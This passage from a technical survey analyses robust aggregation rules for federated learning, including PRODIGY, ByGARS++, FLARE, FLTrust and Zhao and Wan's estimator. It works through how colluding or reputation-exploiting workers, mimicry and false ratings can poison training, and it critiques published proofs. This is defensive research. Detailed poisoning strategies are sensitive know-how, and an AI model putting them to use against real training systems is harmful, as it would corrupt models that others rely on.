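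The benchmark suited FLTrust in two ways. The trusted data came from the same distribution as the workers' data, and the attacks were either general or aimed at other rules. One of the strongest was designed to get past Krum. The results show that FLTrust with a good reference preserves accuracy well against attackers who do not target it. Cao and colleagues also used a good reference but gave the attackers full knowledge of the rule, so they found a lower limit on the share of malicious workers it could tolerate. In Sharma and colleagues' test on the digits, the reference was apparently poor, and FLTrust failed against an attack it had previously withstood.

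### Penalising reports that are too alike

Colluding workers often send very similar reports, so a server can treat unusual similarity as a warning sign. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) proposes a rule that rewards a report for being close to the others in general but penalises it for having neighbours that are too close. The rule uses no trusted data, but it requires most workers to be honest and the server to know f, the number of faulty workers.

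Each score is the product of two parts:

1. **Proximity.** The server lists a report's squared distances to all the others, leaves out the f − 1 smallest and the f largest, and divides 1 by the sum of the rest.
2. **Dissimilarity.** The server takes the report and its f − 1 nearest neighbours and divides their standard deviation by the length of their mean.

The method then sets the f lowest scores to zero and averages the remaining reports, weighted by their scores. Suppose three honest workers report 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, two colluders both report 2.0, and f is 2.

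| Report | Proximity | Dissimilarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 11.1 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 2.0 (both) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is 1.03, the same as the honest average to two decimal places. A plain average would give 1.42.

Ergisi and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 using ten workers with very unequal data, three of them faulty. They strengthened the median by first replacing each report with the average of its nearest neighbours. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the two IPM columns, the faulty workers send small and large multiples of the reversed honest average.

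| Rule | No attack | ALIE | IPM, small | IPM, large | Wrong labels | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.3 | 14.5 | 68.2 | 10.0 | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| Strengthened median | 77.1 | 11.7 | 53.4 | 68.4 | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| PRODIGY | 74.7 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 61.5 |

PRODIGY's worst result was 61.5%, while every other rule failed under at least one attack. Its greatest advantage was under ALIE, which uses small coordinated shifts. On FEMNIST, with 30 of 100 workers faulty, PRODIGY reached 87.5% under ALIE, and no other rule averaged more than 23%.

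However, the ALIE and IPM attackers in these tests all sent identical reports. With f set to the true number of attackers, each attacker's f − 1 nearest neighbours were the other attackers, so its dissimilarity was zero and the server discarded its report. Ergisi and colleagues tuned the strength of these attacks against each defence, but did not test colluders whose reports varied as much as honest ones. They leave finding the colluders' best strategy to future work.

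Reversed gradients lack this uniformity. Each faulty worker computed a gradient from its own data before reversing it, so the false reports differed from one another. The honest reports differed too, and some were closer to a reversed gradient than to another honest report. In a test where workers reported running averages of their gradients, PRODIGY reached 46.7% accuracy under this attack, compared with 64.0% for plain averaging.

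The server can also give less weight to honest workers with similar data. Suppose the honest reports are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, and the faulty ones are 1.9 and 2.1. The two identical honest reports have zero dissimilarity, so the server discards them and keeps both faulty reports. The result is 1.39, although the honest average is 1.1. Exact matches are unlikely when each worker draws its own random examples, but a milder penalty could affect workers with overlapping data, such as two clinics that treat many of the same patients.

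This penalty had little effect on accuracy when Ergisi and colleagues divided the data evenly. Without an attack, PRODIGY reached 85.7%, compared with 85.9% for plain averaging. The difference was probably small because all the workers' reports were about equally similar and only relative scores matter. The penalty would probably do the most harm when a small group of honest workers has nearly identical data and the other workers' data differ, but the experiments did not include this case.

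## How a faulty worker can exploit a reputation it has earned

A hostile worker can earn a good reputation with honest reports, then send harmful ones that get more weight because of that reputation. Researchers described this problem in online marketplaces and file-sharing networks long before anyone used reputations in federated learning. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) studied nodes in a peer-to-peer network that behave well until others trust them and then misbehave, or that keep switching between the two. It also covered nodes whose behaviour changes gradually and groups that submit false ratings. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) had already analysed people who escape a bad reputation by changing their names.

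### Good reports first, harmful ones later

In ByGARS++, the server weights a report by the reputation its sender earned in earlier rounds, and updates that reputation only afterwards. Suppose the squared length of the true gradient stays at 4, so that an honest worker's reputation settles at 4. The worker then starts sending the reversed gradient, which scores −4 in every round. If the memory rate α is 0.1, its reputation after k such rounds is

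−4 + 8 × 0.9^k.

This is still 0.25 after six rounds and drops to −0.17 after the seventh. Because the update comes after the weighting, the first seven reversed reports all get positive weights, starting with 4, 3.2 and 2.48. These weights add up to 13.7, so the attack undoes about three and a half rounds of the worker's honest contributions.

Once the worker's reputation is negative, the server flips its reversed reports back into useful ones. But the worker can then send honest gradients again, which the server now reverses. By switching every round, the worker can keep its reputation close to zero and always of the wrong sign, negative when it sends an honest gradient and positive when it sends a reversed one. With α = 0.1, this subtracts about 0.21 times the true gradient in each round, while an honest worker adds 4 times the gradient, so constant switching does little damage.

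The table shows the trade-off between a short lag and stable reputations for honest workers. Its last column assumes that an honest worker's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8, and that the worker's reputation is roughly normally distributed.

| Memory rate α | Reversed reports with positive weight | Sum of those weights | Chance that an honest reputation is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
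| 0.02 | 35 | 62.8 | Under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 13.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5.6 | 12% |

A faster memory also helps the worker that alternates every round. With α = 0.3, that worker subtracts 0.71 times the gradient per round instead of 0.21 times.

This behaviour breaks the ByGARS++ theorem's assumption that each worker's multiplier keeps the same distribution throughout training. The theorem also requires α to shrink toward zero, which lengthens the lag as training goes on. At α = 0.001, the value Regatti and colleagues started with on CIFAR-10, a settled reputation would take 693 rounds of reversed gradients to turn negative.

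If the server does not limit the length of reports, even a very short lag lets a trusted worker do all its damage with one long report. *Dynamic behavior assessment protocol for secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, a 2023 paper, reports that its method removed participants with changing behaviour from a serverless network in two rounds, but by then one long report would already have gone through.

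Srivatsa and colleagues found that a longer memory can make an attacker put more effort into recovering its reputation. They measured this effort as the average amount by which the attacker's behaviour was better than its reputation. For an attacker that switched between good and bad behaviour every 10 time units, remembering 15 units instead of 5 made the effort almost five times as high, because the attacker had to behave well for longer to recover. They also point out that an attacker who knows the length of the memory can time its switches to match. To lengthen the memory without storing every past value, they average older behaviour over increasingly long spans, so that eight numbers cover 256 periods.

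### Checking the current report first

The server can avoid the lag by testing each report before applying the worker's reputation, as BANT does with the trusted loss. A reversed gradient would usually fail that test immediately.

This does not help against a report that passes the test and still does harm, such as one at 45 degrees to the trusted gradient g0. Reputation can even make such an attack stronger, because multiplying scores by reputation widens any gap between them, including one that favours the faulty workers. In an earlier example, 20 of 100 workers sent that report, the honest workers' cosines with g0 were only 0.2, and the faulty workers held 47% of the weight under FLTrust. Suppose the server multiplies each score by a reputation equal to the worker's average score. A faulty worker's weight becomes 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 and an honest worker's 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the faulty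 share rises to 76%. If the honest cosines are 0.8, the faulty share falls slightly, from 18% to 16%.

### Reputations that fall faster than they rise

Another reply is to make trust harder to gain than to lose. In one of their simulations, Srivatsa and colleagues calculated a node's trust value as

0.2R + 0.8H + γ(R − H),

where R is its current rating, H is its average past rating, and γ is 0.05 if the node has improved and 0.2 if it has got worse. A node that drops from a steady 0.9 to a rating of 0.1 sees its trust value fall by 0.32, to 0.58. A node that improves from 0.1 to 0.9 gains only 0.20.

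In *FLARE*, a worker's reputation starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a round that looks benign and falls by 0.15 after one that looks suspicious. The gains and losses balance when the server flags a quarter of the worker's reports as suspicious. An attacker can therefore keep attacking while its reputation rises, as long as the server flags fewer than a quarter of its reports.

The same threshold applies to honest workers. In Shrestha and Joshi's experiment with severe differences between workers' data, the server rejected about 23% of honest reports. At that rate, an honest worker's reputation would barely rise. Zeno++ rejected about half. At that rate, an honest worker's reputation would drop by 0.05 per round on average, falling from 0.5 to zero in about ten rounds.

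The researchers tested FLARE on an attacker that behaves honestly in 70% of rounds and attacks in the other 30%. Even if the server catches every attack, the attacker's reputation falls by an average of only 0.01 per round it takes part in, so the reputation would need about 25 such rounds to drop from 0.5 to 0.25, around the level at which the server excludes a worker. Training lasted 200 rounds and used 10 of the 100 workers in each, so an average worker took part only 20 times.

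FLARE nevertheless did well against this attacker. With 20% of workers malicious, it reached 92.5% accuracy on MNIST, 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and 83.7% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Removing the rule that lowers reputations lowered accuracy by 7.8, 6.8 and 4.6 percentage points, respectively. But removing it also lowered accuracy by 4.4, 6.0 and 4.2 points when the attackers sent random noise without first behaving well, so much of the rule's benefit depended little on whether attackers switched behaviour.

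It is also unclear how the steps of 0.05 and 0.15 affected the results. In the published algorithm, the server overwrites these steps before it averages the reports, because it recalculates each participating worker's reputation from three new scores. Only one of those scores directly carries over its value from the previous round.

### Slow drift

A worker that turns bad gradually gains less from its reputation than one that turns bad suddenly. In the ByGARS++ example, suppose the worker's multiplier falls steadily from 1 to −1 over 40 rounds. The multiplier becomes negative after round 20, and the reputation becomes negative about ten rounds later. By then, the harmful reports have subtracted a total of about 1.4 times the true gradient, compared with 13.7 times for the sudden switch. In simulations by Srivatsa and colleagues, smooth changes also cost the attacker more, at 1.36 times the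 cost of regular, abrupt ones.

Drift is more dangerous when no single report is bad enough to lower the worker's score. FLARE introduces an attack of this kind, called statistical mimicry. Each malicious worker mixes its honest update with an artificial one that resembles other workers' updates, then adds a small push in the same direction every round. The table shows FLARE's accuracy in per cent with 20% of workers malicious. ALIE is the attack that uses small coordinated shifts.

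| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest in 70% of rounds | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| ALIE | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |

It is unclear what the figures in the last two rows measure, because the paper gives almost identical numbers for how well FLARE identified malicious workers. Either way, FLARE did much worse against these attacks on the two harder datasets.

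The design of the scores helps explain why. One score compares a worker's update with the average of that worker's own past updates. If honest updates average (1, 0) and an attacker always sends (1, 0.3), the attacker's history also averages (1, 0.3), so its cosine with that history is 1. An honest worker with noisy updates would score lower. Another score measures distance from the average of the round's updates, which the attacker keeps small. The third depends on how regularly a worker takes part and responds, not on what its updates contain. A longer record of these scores would therefore not expose the attacker's constant push in the second coordinate.

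### Returning under a new name

A worker with a bad reputation can leave and register again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied this with a repeated game in which random pairs of players choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. But if players can change their names freely, one can cheat, collect 2 and return as a newcomer.

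They proved that with many players and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can freely take new names.

For a server, the equivalent is a low starting weight. FLARE starts newcomers at 0.5, so any worker whose weight is below 0.5 gains by rejoining under a new name. ByGARS++ starts them at 0, which removes the immediate gain. In the example with α = 0.1, a newcomer needs 30 honest rounds to reach a reputation of 3.8. During those rounds it adds about 82 times the true gradient, and if it then reverses its reports, it subtracts only about 13 times that gradient before its reputation turns negative. The server benefits overall if later training can repair the harm, but earlier good work does not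 remove a backdoor planted in the last few rounds.

Low starting weights also delay honest newcomers. In an open training run like the one Avraham and colleagues described, where machines constantly join and leave, a long trial period could waste a lot of computation. And if the starting weight is above zero, an attacker can still gain influence by adding many workers. Two hundred newcomers with a weight of 0.05 each have as much weight as ten fully trusted workers.

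Making new identities harder to obtain addresses both rejoining and large numbers of fake workers. Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee, which would let a group trust newcomers from the start but would keep out honest people who expect to gain little from taking part. They prefer a certificate that gives each person one permanent identifier within a community without revealing who the person is. A person the community excludes could not return under another name. This requires a provider that can tell when the same person applies twice, which is easy in a federation of known hospitals but much harder in a network that anyone can join.

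### Participants who rate one another

When no server judges the reports, participants may have to rate each other, and they can lie. Colluders can praise one another or give honest participants bad ratings. Giving more weight to ratings from participants with good reputations is an incomplete defence, because a participant can provide good service and still lie about its competitors.

Srivatsa and colleagues instead let each node compare other nodes' ratings with its own. A rater's weight depends on its similarity to the node, which is 1 minus the root mean square difference between their ratings of the nodes both have dealt with. Suppose a node has rated three others 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A rater that gave them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 has a similarity of 0.9, while one that gave them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.26. This worked better than weighting by reputation when many nodes were malicious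 or colluded. The reference is the node's own experience, so a node with little experience has little to compare.

von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested attacks on the ratings themselves. Their nodes record ratings on a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single node can alter. Each node rates another by the cube of the cosine similarity between their models. A program on the ledger averages the ratings of each node and sharply reduces any average that is too far from the median. The nodes then use the results to weight one another's models.

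Von der Assen and colleagues used ten nodes to train a model on handwritten digits. When some nodes added random noise to their models, accuracy stayed high even with half of the nodes malicious. But the malicious nodes rated each other higher than the honest nodes rated each other, because their models were more alike. Suppose malicious nodes rate each other 0.9, honest nodes rate each other 0.7, and ratings between the groups are 0.1. With four malicious nodes out of ten, honest nodes average 0.43 and malicious ones 0.37. With five, honest nodes average 0.37 and malicious ones 0.46, so the malicious nodes have the higher reputation. The researchers explain the high accuracy by saying that each group mainly used its own members' models. That would require a separate reputation for each observer, but the algorithm they published averages everyone's ratings.

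In another test, two of the ten nodes began submitting random ratings in round five. Their reputations fell to zero, and the honest nodes stopped using their models. This may have been a side effect of the small number of attackers. Nodes do not rate themselves, so each attacker received random ratings only from the other attacker, while each honest node received them from both, which would set the attackers' averages apart. In the thesis behind the study, *Distributed Ledger-based Gossiping for Decentralized Federated Learning*, Hunkeler (2024) notes that the random ratings stayed in the system and continued to disturb every node's reputation.

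Deliberate lies could do more damage than random ones, because the penalty for unusual averages also applies to the victims of those lies. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and every node gives every other node 80, except that two colluders give one honest node 0. The victim's average falls to 62, more than three standard deviations below the median. The penalty in the published code would then cut the victim's reputation to less than 2. The experiments did not include this kind of attack. The ledger would permanently record the two false ratings, but it cannot check whether ratings are true.

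## What has been proved, and whether the workers add anything to the trusted data

A server that trusts its own data could train on that data alone, and no faulty worker could then do any harm. Scores and reputations are worthwhile only if they lead to a better model than training on the trusted data alone, even when some workers are hostile. Critics point out that the published proofs do not establish this improvement. Supporters cite experiments in which the workers clearly help.

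### FLTrust's theorem for any number of malicious workers

Cao and colleagues state a convergence theorem for FLTrust that covers "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a curvature between μ and L in every direction, and that each worker takes one training step per round. If w* is the best model and w_t the model after t rounds, the theorem states that

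‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)^t ‖w_0 − w*‖ + 12γΔ₁/ρ.

Here γ is the step size, and Δ₁ measures the error in the trusted gradient. With d parameters and N trusted examples, Δ₁ grows roughly in proportion to √(d/N). The first term is supposed to vanish as training continues, which requires 1 − ρ to be less than 1. Its value is

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 2γL + 24γΔ₂,

where Δ₂ is a second measure of the trusted gradient's error.

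The check that follows does not come from a published critique. It only puts the proof's own step size, γ = μ/(2L²), into this formula. The middle term then equals μ/L. Write x for this ratio, which lies between 0 and 1. Even with a perfect trusted gradient, so that Δ₂ is 0, the error bound is multiplied in every round by

√(1 − x²/4) + x.

This factor is 1.010 for x = 0.01, 1.099 for x = 0.1 and 1.866 for x = 1. It exceeds 1 for every x in the range, because the square root is at least 1 − x²/4 and x is larger than x²/4. The bound therefore never shrinks, and with x = 0.1 its first term is about 111 times the initial error after 50 rounds. Another step size would not help, because the general form of the factor, √(1 − γμ + γ²L²) + 2γL, is above 1 for every positive γ.

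The problem is that the bound in the proof's first lemma is too loose. Even when the trusted gradient g0 is perfect, the bound allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by twice that gradient's length, which is exactly how far the reversed gradient is from the true one. FLTrust can never produce the reversed gradient in this case, because its aggregate always has a positive component along g0. The rule works because of this property, which the proof discards.

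A more careful proof could not establish the whole claim, though. Suppose the loss is ½‖w‖², for which x = 1 and γ = 0.5, the trusted gradient is perfect, and every worker is malicious. At w = (1, 0), the workers all send the vector (0.01, 1), whose cosine with g0 is about 0.01. FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, so the low scores cancel out and the aggregate is that vector at full length. The step moves the model to about (0.995, −0.5), increasing its distance from the best model from 1 to 1.11. The attackers can do the same in every round, increasing the error by 11% each time.

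A step size below about 0.02 would stop this attack. This agrees with the descent condition derived earlier, under which a small enough step lowers the loss if the reference is accurate enough relative to the scores. A correct theorem would need a lower bound on the scores and a step size that depends on that bound. The bound can hold only if workers that agree with g0 carry enough of the weight.

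The flaw is in the proof and does not affect FLTrust's measured performance. But even a correct version of this bound would not show the critics that the workers add anything, because its final term contains the number of trusted examples and nothing about the workers' data.

### Choosing from a short list

Charikar and colleagues studied the general question of whether a large untrusted dataset can reduce the number of verified data points a learner needs, and named this setting semi-verified learning. A share α of the large dataset is genuine and the rest may be anything, while the few verified points come from the genuine distribution. They note that the untrusted data cannot help if all of it may be false, so they assume that α is above zero. Cao and Lai's filter does not need this assumption, because its guarantee holds even if every worker is hostile.

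The learner first uses the untrusted data to make a short list of possible answers. If 30% of the reports are honest, attackers can form at most two other groups of the same size, so there are about three candidates. False reports close to the honest ones do little harm, and those far from them form a separate group. The learner then uses the verified points to choose among the candidates.

Choosing the right answer from a short list takes far less data than estimating it. Suppose the answer is a vector with 10,000 entries, and each verified point has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry. The average of ten verified points then misses the answer by about √(10,000/10), or 32. Suppose also that the list has two candidates, one of them correct, at a distance of 10 from each other. If the learner picks the candidate nearer the average, only the error along the line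 between them matters, and its standard deviation is 1/√10, or 0.32. The learner would pick the wrong candidate only if that error were more than 5, so the choice is practically certain to be correct, even though the average is farther from the answer than the candidates are from each other.

In general, about log m verified points are enough to choose among m candidates. The accuracy of the result then depends on the candidates. Charikar and colleagues estimated a mean with an error of about σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation in every direction. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) points out that in typical results of this kind, the error depends on α but does not shrink as the number of clean samples grows.

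The error from using the verified data alone is about σ√(d/N), which does shrink as N grows. If we set the two errors equal and ignore constants, the untrusted data help only while N is below αd. With 10,000 parameters and 30% of the reports honest, that limit is 3,000 verified points. The workers should therefore help most when the server has a large model and very little trusted data.

A more recent paper, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, removes the fixed error for normally distributed data with the same known spread in every direction. It proves that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε of the truth. The number of verified points needed to find that answer is proportional to log²(1/α)/ε⁴ and does not depend on the number of parameters. With σ = 1, α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, that is about 19,000 points, ignoring constant factors, while direct estimation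 needs about 100 points per parameter. But the list would have around e^192 entries and the method needs even more untrusted samples, so the result shows what is possible in principle and doesn't give a usable rule for training.

### The charge that the workers add almost nothing

Zhao and Wan used this theory to criticize the rules that score reports by a trusted reference. They argue that Cao and Lai's filter, ByGARS, Zeno and Zeno++ all have an error of order √(d/N). Using the trusted data alone gives an error of the same order, so on their analysis a server gains little by collecting reports from hundreds of workers.

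The distance filter accepts reports inside a ball around g0, and the ball's radius must be at least as large as the error in g0 to let honest reports in. Attackers can then place reports anywhere inside the ball, including on the side away from the true gradient, and the average can end up about as wrong as g0 was. Part of the permanent error in BANT's theorem likewise depends on the number of trusted examples, however many workers are honest.

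With 50 trusted examples, √(d/N) is 0.7 for a model with 25 parameters, 2 for one with 200, and 22 for one with 25,000. Zhao and Wan conclude that the older rules do not suit large models.

### Using the trusted data only where the reports disagree

Their own estimator gives the trusted data a smaller job. It works as follows:

1. The server finds the direction in which the reports vary most, then the direction at a right angle to it in which they vary next most, and so on.
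2. If the variance in the p-th direction is at or above a threshold λ, the server removes some reports at random, with a higher chance for those that lie far from the mean in the first p directions. It then returns to step 1.
3. Once that variance is below λ, the server stops removing reports. It takes the first p components of the gradient from the trusted data and all the others from the mean of the remaining reports.

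A case with two parameters and p = 1 illustrates the last step. Suppose the true gradient is (1, 1). Two honest workers report (0.9, 1) and (1.1, 1), and three faulty ones report (0.9, −3), (1, −3) and (1.1, −3). The trusted data give (1.6, 1.3). The reported values are close together in the first entry, where their mean is 1, but far apart in the second, where their mean is −1.4. The server therefore takes 1 from the workers and 1.3 from the trusted data. The result, (1, 1.3), is 0.3 away from the true gradient, compared with 0.67 for the trusted data alone and 2.4 for the mean of the reports.

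A small p is enough because attackers cannot create strong disagreement in many directions at once. If 30% of the reports are honest (α = 0.3), there is room for about three groups of that size, and the centres of three groups differ in only two directions. Zhao and Wan's proof requires p to be more than 8/α, which is at least 27 directions in this case. With 27 directions and 50 trusted examples, the trusted data contribute an error of about σ√(27/50), or 0.7σ, instead of 22σ for all 25,000 parameters.

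If the trusted data stay secret, their errors are independent of the directions that the reports determine, because the server does not use the data until the last step.

### How strong the guarantee is

Zhao and Wan prove that the expected squared error is at most

3σ²p/N + 15λ/(2α),

plus a term that quickly becomes negligible as the number of reports grows. If the faulty workers are a random selection, λ must be more than 32σ²(1 + 2d/(αm)), where m is the number of reports. With enough reports, the error is then of order σ/√α. An attacker who can inspect all the honest reports before deciding which ones to replace can do more damage, and the order rises to σ/α. If a tenth of the reports are honest, these are 3.2σ and 10σ before constants.

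In training, each report averages the gradients of n examples, which makes it more accurate than a single data point. For a strongly convex loss and randomly selected faulty workers, the final model's error is then of order

(σ/√α)(1/√N + 1/√n),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of parameters no longer appears, so on paper this answers the charge against the older rules.

They also prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below σ/√(2α) against randomly placed faults, or below σ/(√2·α) against the stronger attacker. Their upper bounds match these limits except for constants, and they call the estimator optimal. However, the lower bound applies only if the number of trusted examples is at most

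ln(d/4) / (2α(ln(2/α) + 1)).

With a million parameters and 30% of the workers honest, this allows at most seven trusted examples. Zhao and Wan used 50 in their experiments, so the proof does not rule out a better estimator in their setting. A server with enough trusted examples could do better by ignoring the workers' reports.

The condition on the number of workers is a bigger practical obstacle. The guarantee is independent of the number of parameters d only if the number of workers m grows in proportion to d/α, where α is the fraction of workers that are honest. A model with 25,000 parameters would therefore need more than 80,000 workers when 30% are honest. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no satisfactory bound when parameters greatly outnumber workers, which is usual in federated learning. Their own test on handwritten digits used 500 workers to train a network with about 25,000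 parameters. With those numbers, the required λ is more than 300 times what it would be with unlimited workers.

### Tests of the estimator

Zhao and Wan tested the estimator on linear regression with 25 to 200 parameters, 50,000 data points divided among 500 workers, and 50 trusted points. With 70% of the workers faulty, all the rules performed about equally at 25 parameters. The new estimator was clearly ahead at 50, and at 100 or more the distance filter and the Zeno-style rule no longer converged properly. The server cannot determine 100 parameters from 50 trusted points, but the 150 honest workers held about 15,000 points between them. With 30% of the workers faulty, every rule worked, though the new one was still the best.

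The digit test gave a similar ranking. With 70% of the workers faulty, the distance filter made no useful progress in the first ten rounds and remained behind afterwards. The Zeno-style rule did much better, and the new estimator did best.

These tests support the claim that workers can supply what a small trusted dataset lacks, but they provide little evidence about resistance to attack. In the regression test, each faulty worker sent random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.2. Averaging all 500 reports would have given 30% of the true gradient plus random noise of about 0.02 per entry. Plain averaging with a larger step would probably have done well, but Zhao and Wan compared only rules that use trusted data. Attackers who all pushed in the same direction would have been a better test, because the estimator is designed to detect such directions.

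### Training on the trusted data alone

The simplest way to test whether the workers help is to train a second model without them. Cao and colleagues did this on the unevenly divided handwritten digits. The model trained only on the server's data had an error of 0.21, while FLTrust's was 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 when 20% of the workers were malicious. Including the workers therefore removed more than two-thirds of the errors, even under attack.

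In a more demanding comparison, Shestakov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, six of which used wrong labels. Their rule, Grad-BANT, combines the inner-product score described earlier with BANT's smoothing of weights over rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where "best" is the highest accuracy during training and "final" is the accuracy at the end.

| Trusted images | Trusted data alone, best | With workers, best | With workers, final |
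|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.7 | 84.4 | 68.3 |
| 500 | 43.9 | 84.1 | 67.4 |
| 1,000 | 54.2 | 83.9 | 62.2 |
| 1,500 | 60.9 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 | 65.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 |

For the runs with workers, the study's text gives accuracies of 89.4% with 100 trusted images and 91.3% with 1,500, both higher than the figures in its table. The table is more believable, because 91.3% would be higher than the 91.0% that Grad-BANT reached without any attack in twice as many rounds.

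By either set of figures, the workers helped a great deal. The four honest workers held roughly 20,000 correctly labelled images, many times more than the server had. Longer training would not have closed the gap, because the model trained on trusted data alone had almost stopped improving by the halfway point.

The gap is smaller if an operator cannot tell when to stop training and ends up with the final model. With 1,000 trusted images, the final model was only eight points more accurate than the best one trained without workers. A larger trusted dataset hardly changed the best accuracy, but it seems to have kept training stable near the end.

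The trusted images also had to cover every class. With 1,500 images from five of the ten classes, accuracy peaked at 82.8% but ended at 63.6%, and with only two classes it never rose above 16%. Removing the colour from the trusted images lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. A server can apparently use trusted data that look different from the workers' data, as long as no class is missing.

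Wrong labels are a fairly mild attack, and the workers were less useful under stronger ones. Grad-BANT reached 53.9% accuracy when 60% of the workers used ALIE, the attack with small coordinated shifts, and 53.4% when 60% sent random vectors. Both results are below the 60.9% reached by training on 1,500 trusted images alone. FLTrust fell to about 10% under ALIE and two other attacks, which is worse than training on 100 trusted images, but its accuracy was low even without an attack, as in the BANT tests.

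Grad-BANT did much better against IPM, in which attackers reverse the honest average, reaching 82.7% with seven of the ten workers faulty. So whether the workers are worth including depends on how the faulty ones attack as well as how many there are.

### Sending shorter vectors

In most of these runs, the workers compressed their reports with the random matrices described earlier. In the simplest version, a Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, a worker computes each entry of the short vector by giving every entry of the gradient a random plus or minus sign, adding them up, and dividing the sum by a constant. The server sends all workers a seed so that they generate the same signs.

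The inner product of two compressed vectors equals, on average, the inner product of the originals, because the cross terms have random signs and cancel out. The server can therefore score a report without receiving it in full. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the compressed vectors by the transpose of the compression matrix to get an update of the original size.

Storing one random matrix for the whole network would take about 37 million megabytes. Shestakov and colleagues instead multiply each layer's parameters by smaller random matrices, which together take 70 megabytes. Halving the size of the reports changed the angle between a worker's gradient and the trusted one by about one degree on average, and reducing them to a tenth of their size changed it by about four.

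With 60% of the workers using wrong labels, one version of the projection still reached 83.8% accuracy at a tenth of the original size. Sending a random tenth of the gradient's entries instead gave only 54.6%, because inner products computed from those entries were much less accurate.

Compression reduces the amount of communication but does not improve the reference, because a projection that preserves angles also preserves the error in the trusted gradient. The permanent error term therefore remains in Shestakov and colleagues' theorem. Like the older proofs, the theorem does not show that a server with workers does better than one without them, although the experiments do.

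### Why weak guarantees and good results can both be right

An error bound of √(d/N) limits how badly a rule can do under the worst attack the proof allows, but it does not predict the error under a particular attack. The classifier in Shestakov and colleagues' experiments has about 11 million parameters, so √(d/N) is more than 300 with 100 trusted images. We can learn almost nothing about either way of training from a bound that large.

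The trusted gradient can also work well for judging reports even when it is a poor estimate of the true gradient. In the earlier example, the true gradient has a squared length of 1, and the noise has a total variance of 4 in each honest report and 1 in g0. If the noise is spread evenly over 10,000 parameters, the error in g0 is as long as the true gradient, so a step along g0 alone would be poor.

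The errors in the trusted reference g0 and in an honest report are almost at right angles to each other, so the inner product of g0 and the report is close to 1 for every honest worker and typically varies by only about 3%. Honest workers therefore get nearly equal weights, and their errors cancel when the server averages their reports. With 40 honest workers, the squared error of the average is about 4/40, or 0.1, which is a tenth of g0's. Very little of g0's error gets into the result, because the server uses g0 only to set the weights.

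If 60 faulty workers sent random vectors, their cosines with g0 would be around 0.01 in magnitude, compared with 0.32 for honest workers. FLTrust would give the faulty workers together about 2% of the weight.

The worst case looks different because attackers can choose reports that exploit the error in g0. If they know the trusted data, they can mirror the honest reports and cancel everything the workers add. Without that knowledge, they can still agree on a harmful direction that earns a reasonable score, so that their errors add up instead of cancelling. A proof that covers every attack has to allow for such attacks, but the tests with wrong labels did not include them. Under ALIE, where attackers do coordinate, Grad-BANT lost most of its advantage.

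An operator can test whether the workers help in a given run without settling the theory first. The server trains one model on part of its trusted data and another with the workers, then compares them on held-out trusted examples. Like choosing from a short list, this takes few examples. A gap of seven points, like the one between 60.9% and 53.9%, would show up on 500 held-out images almost every time. The comparison guards against a loss of ordinary accuracy but would miss a backdoor.
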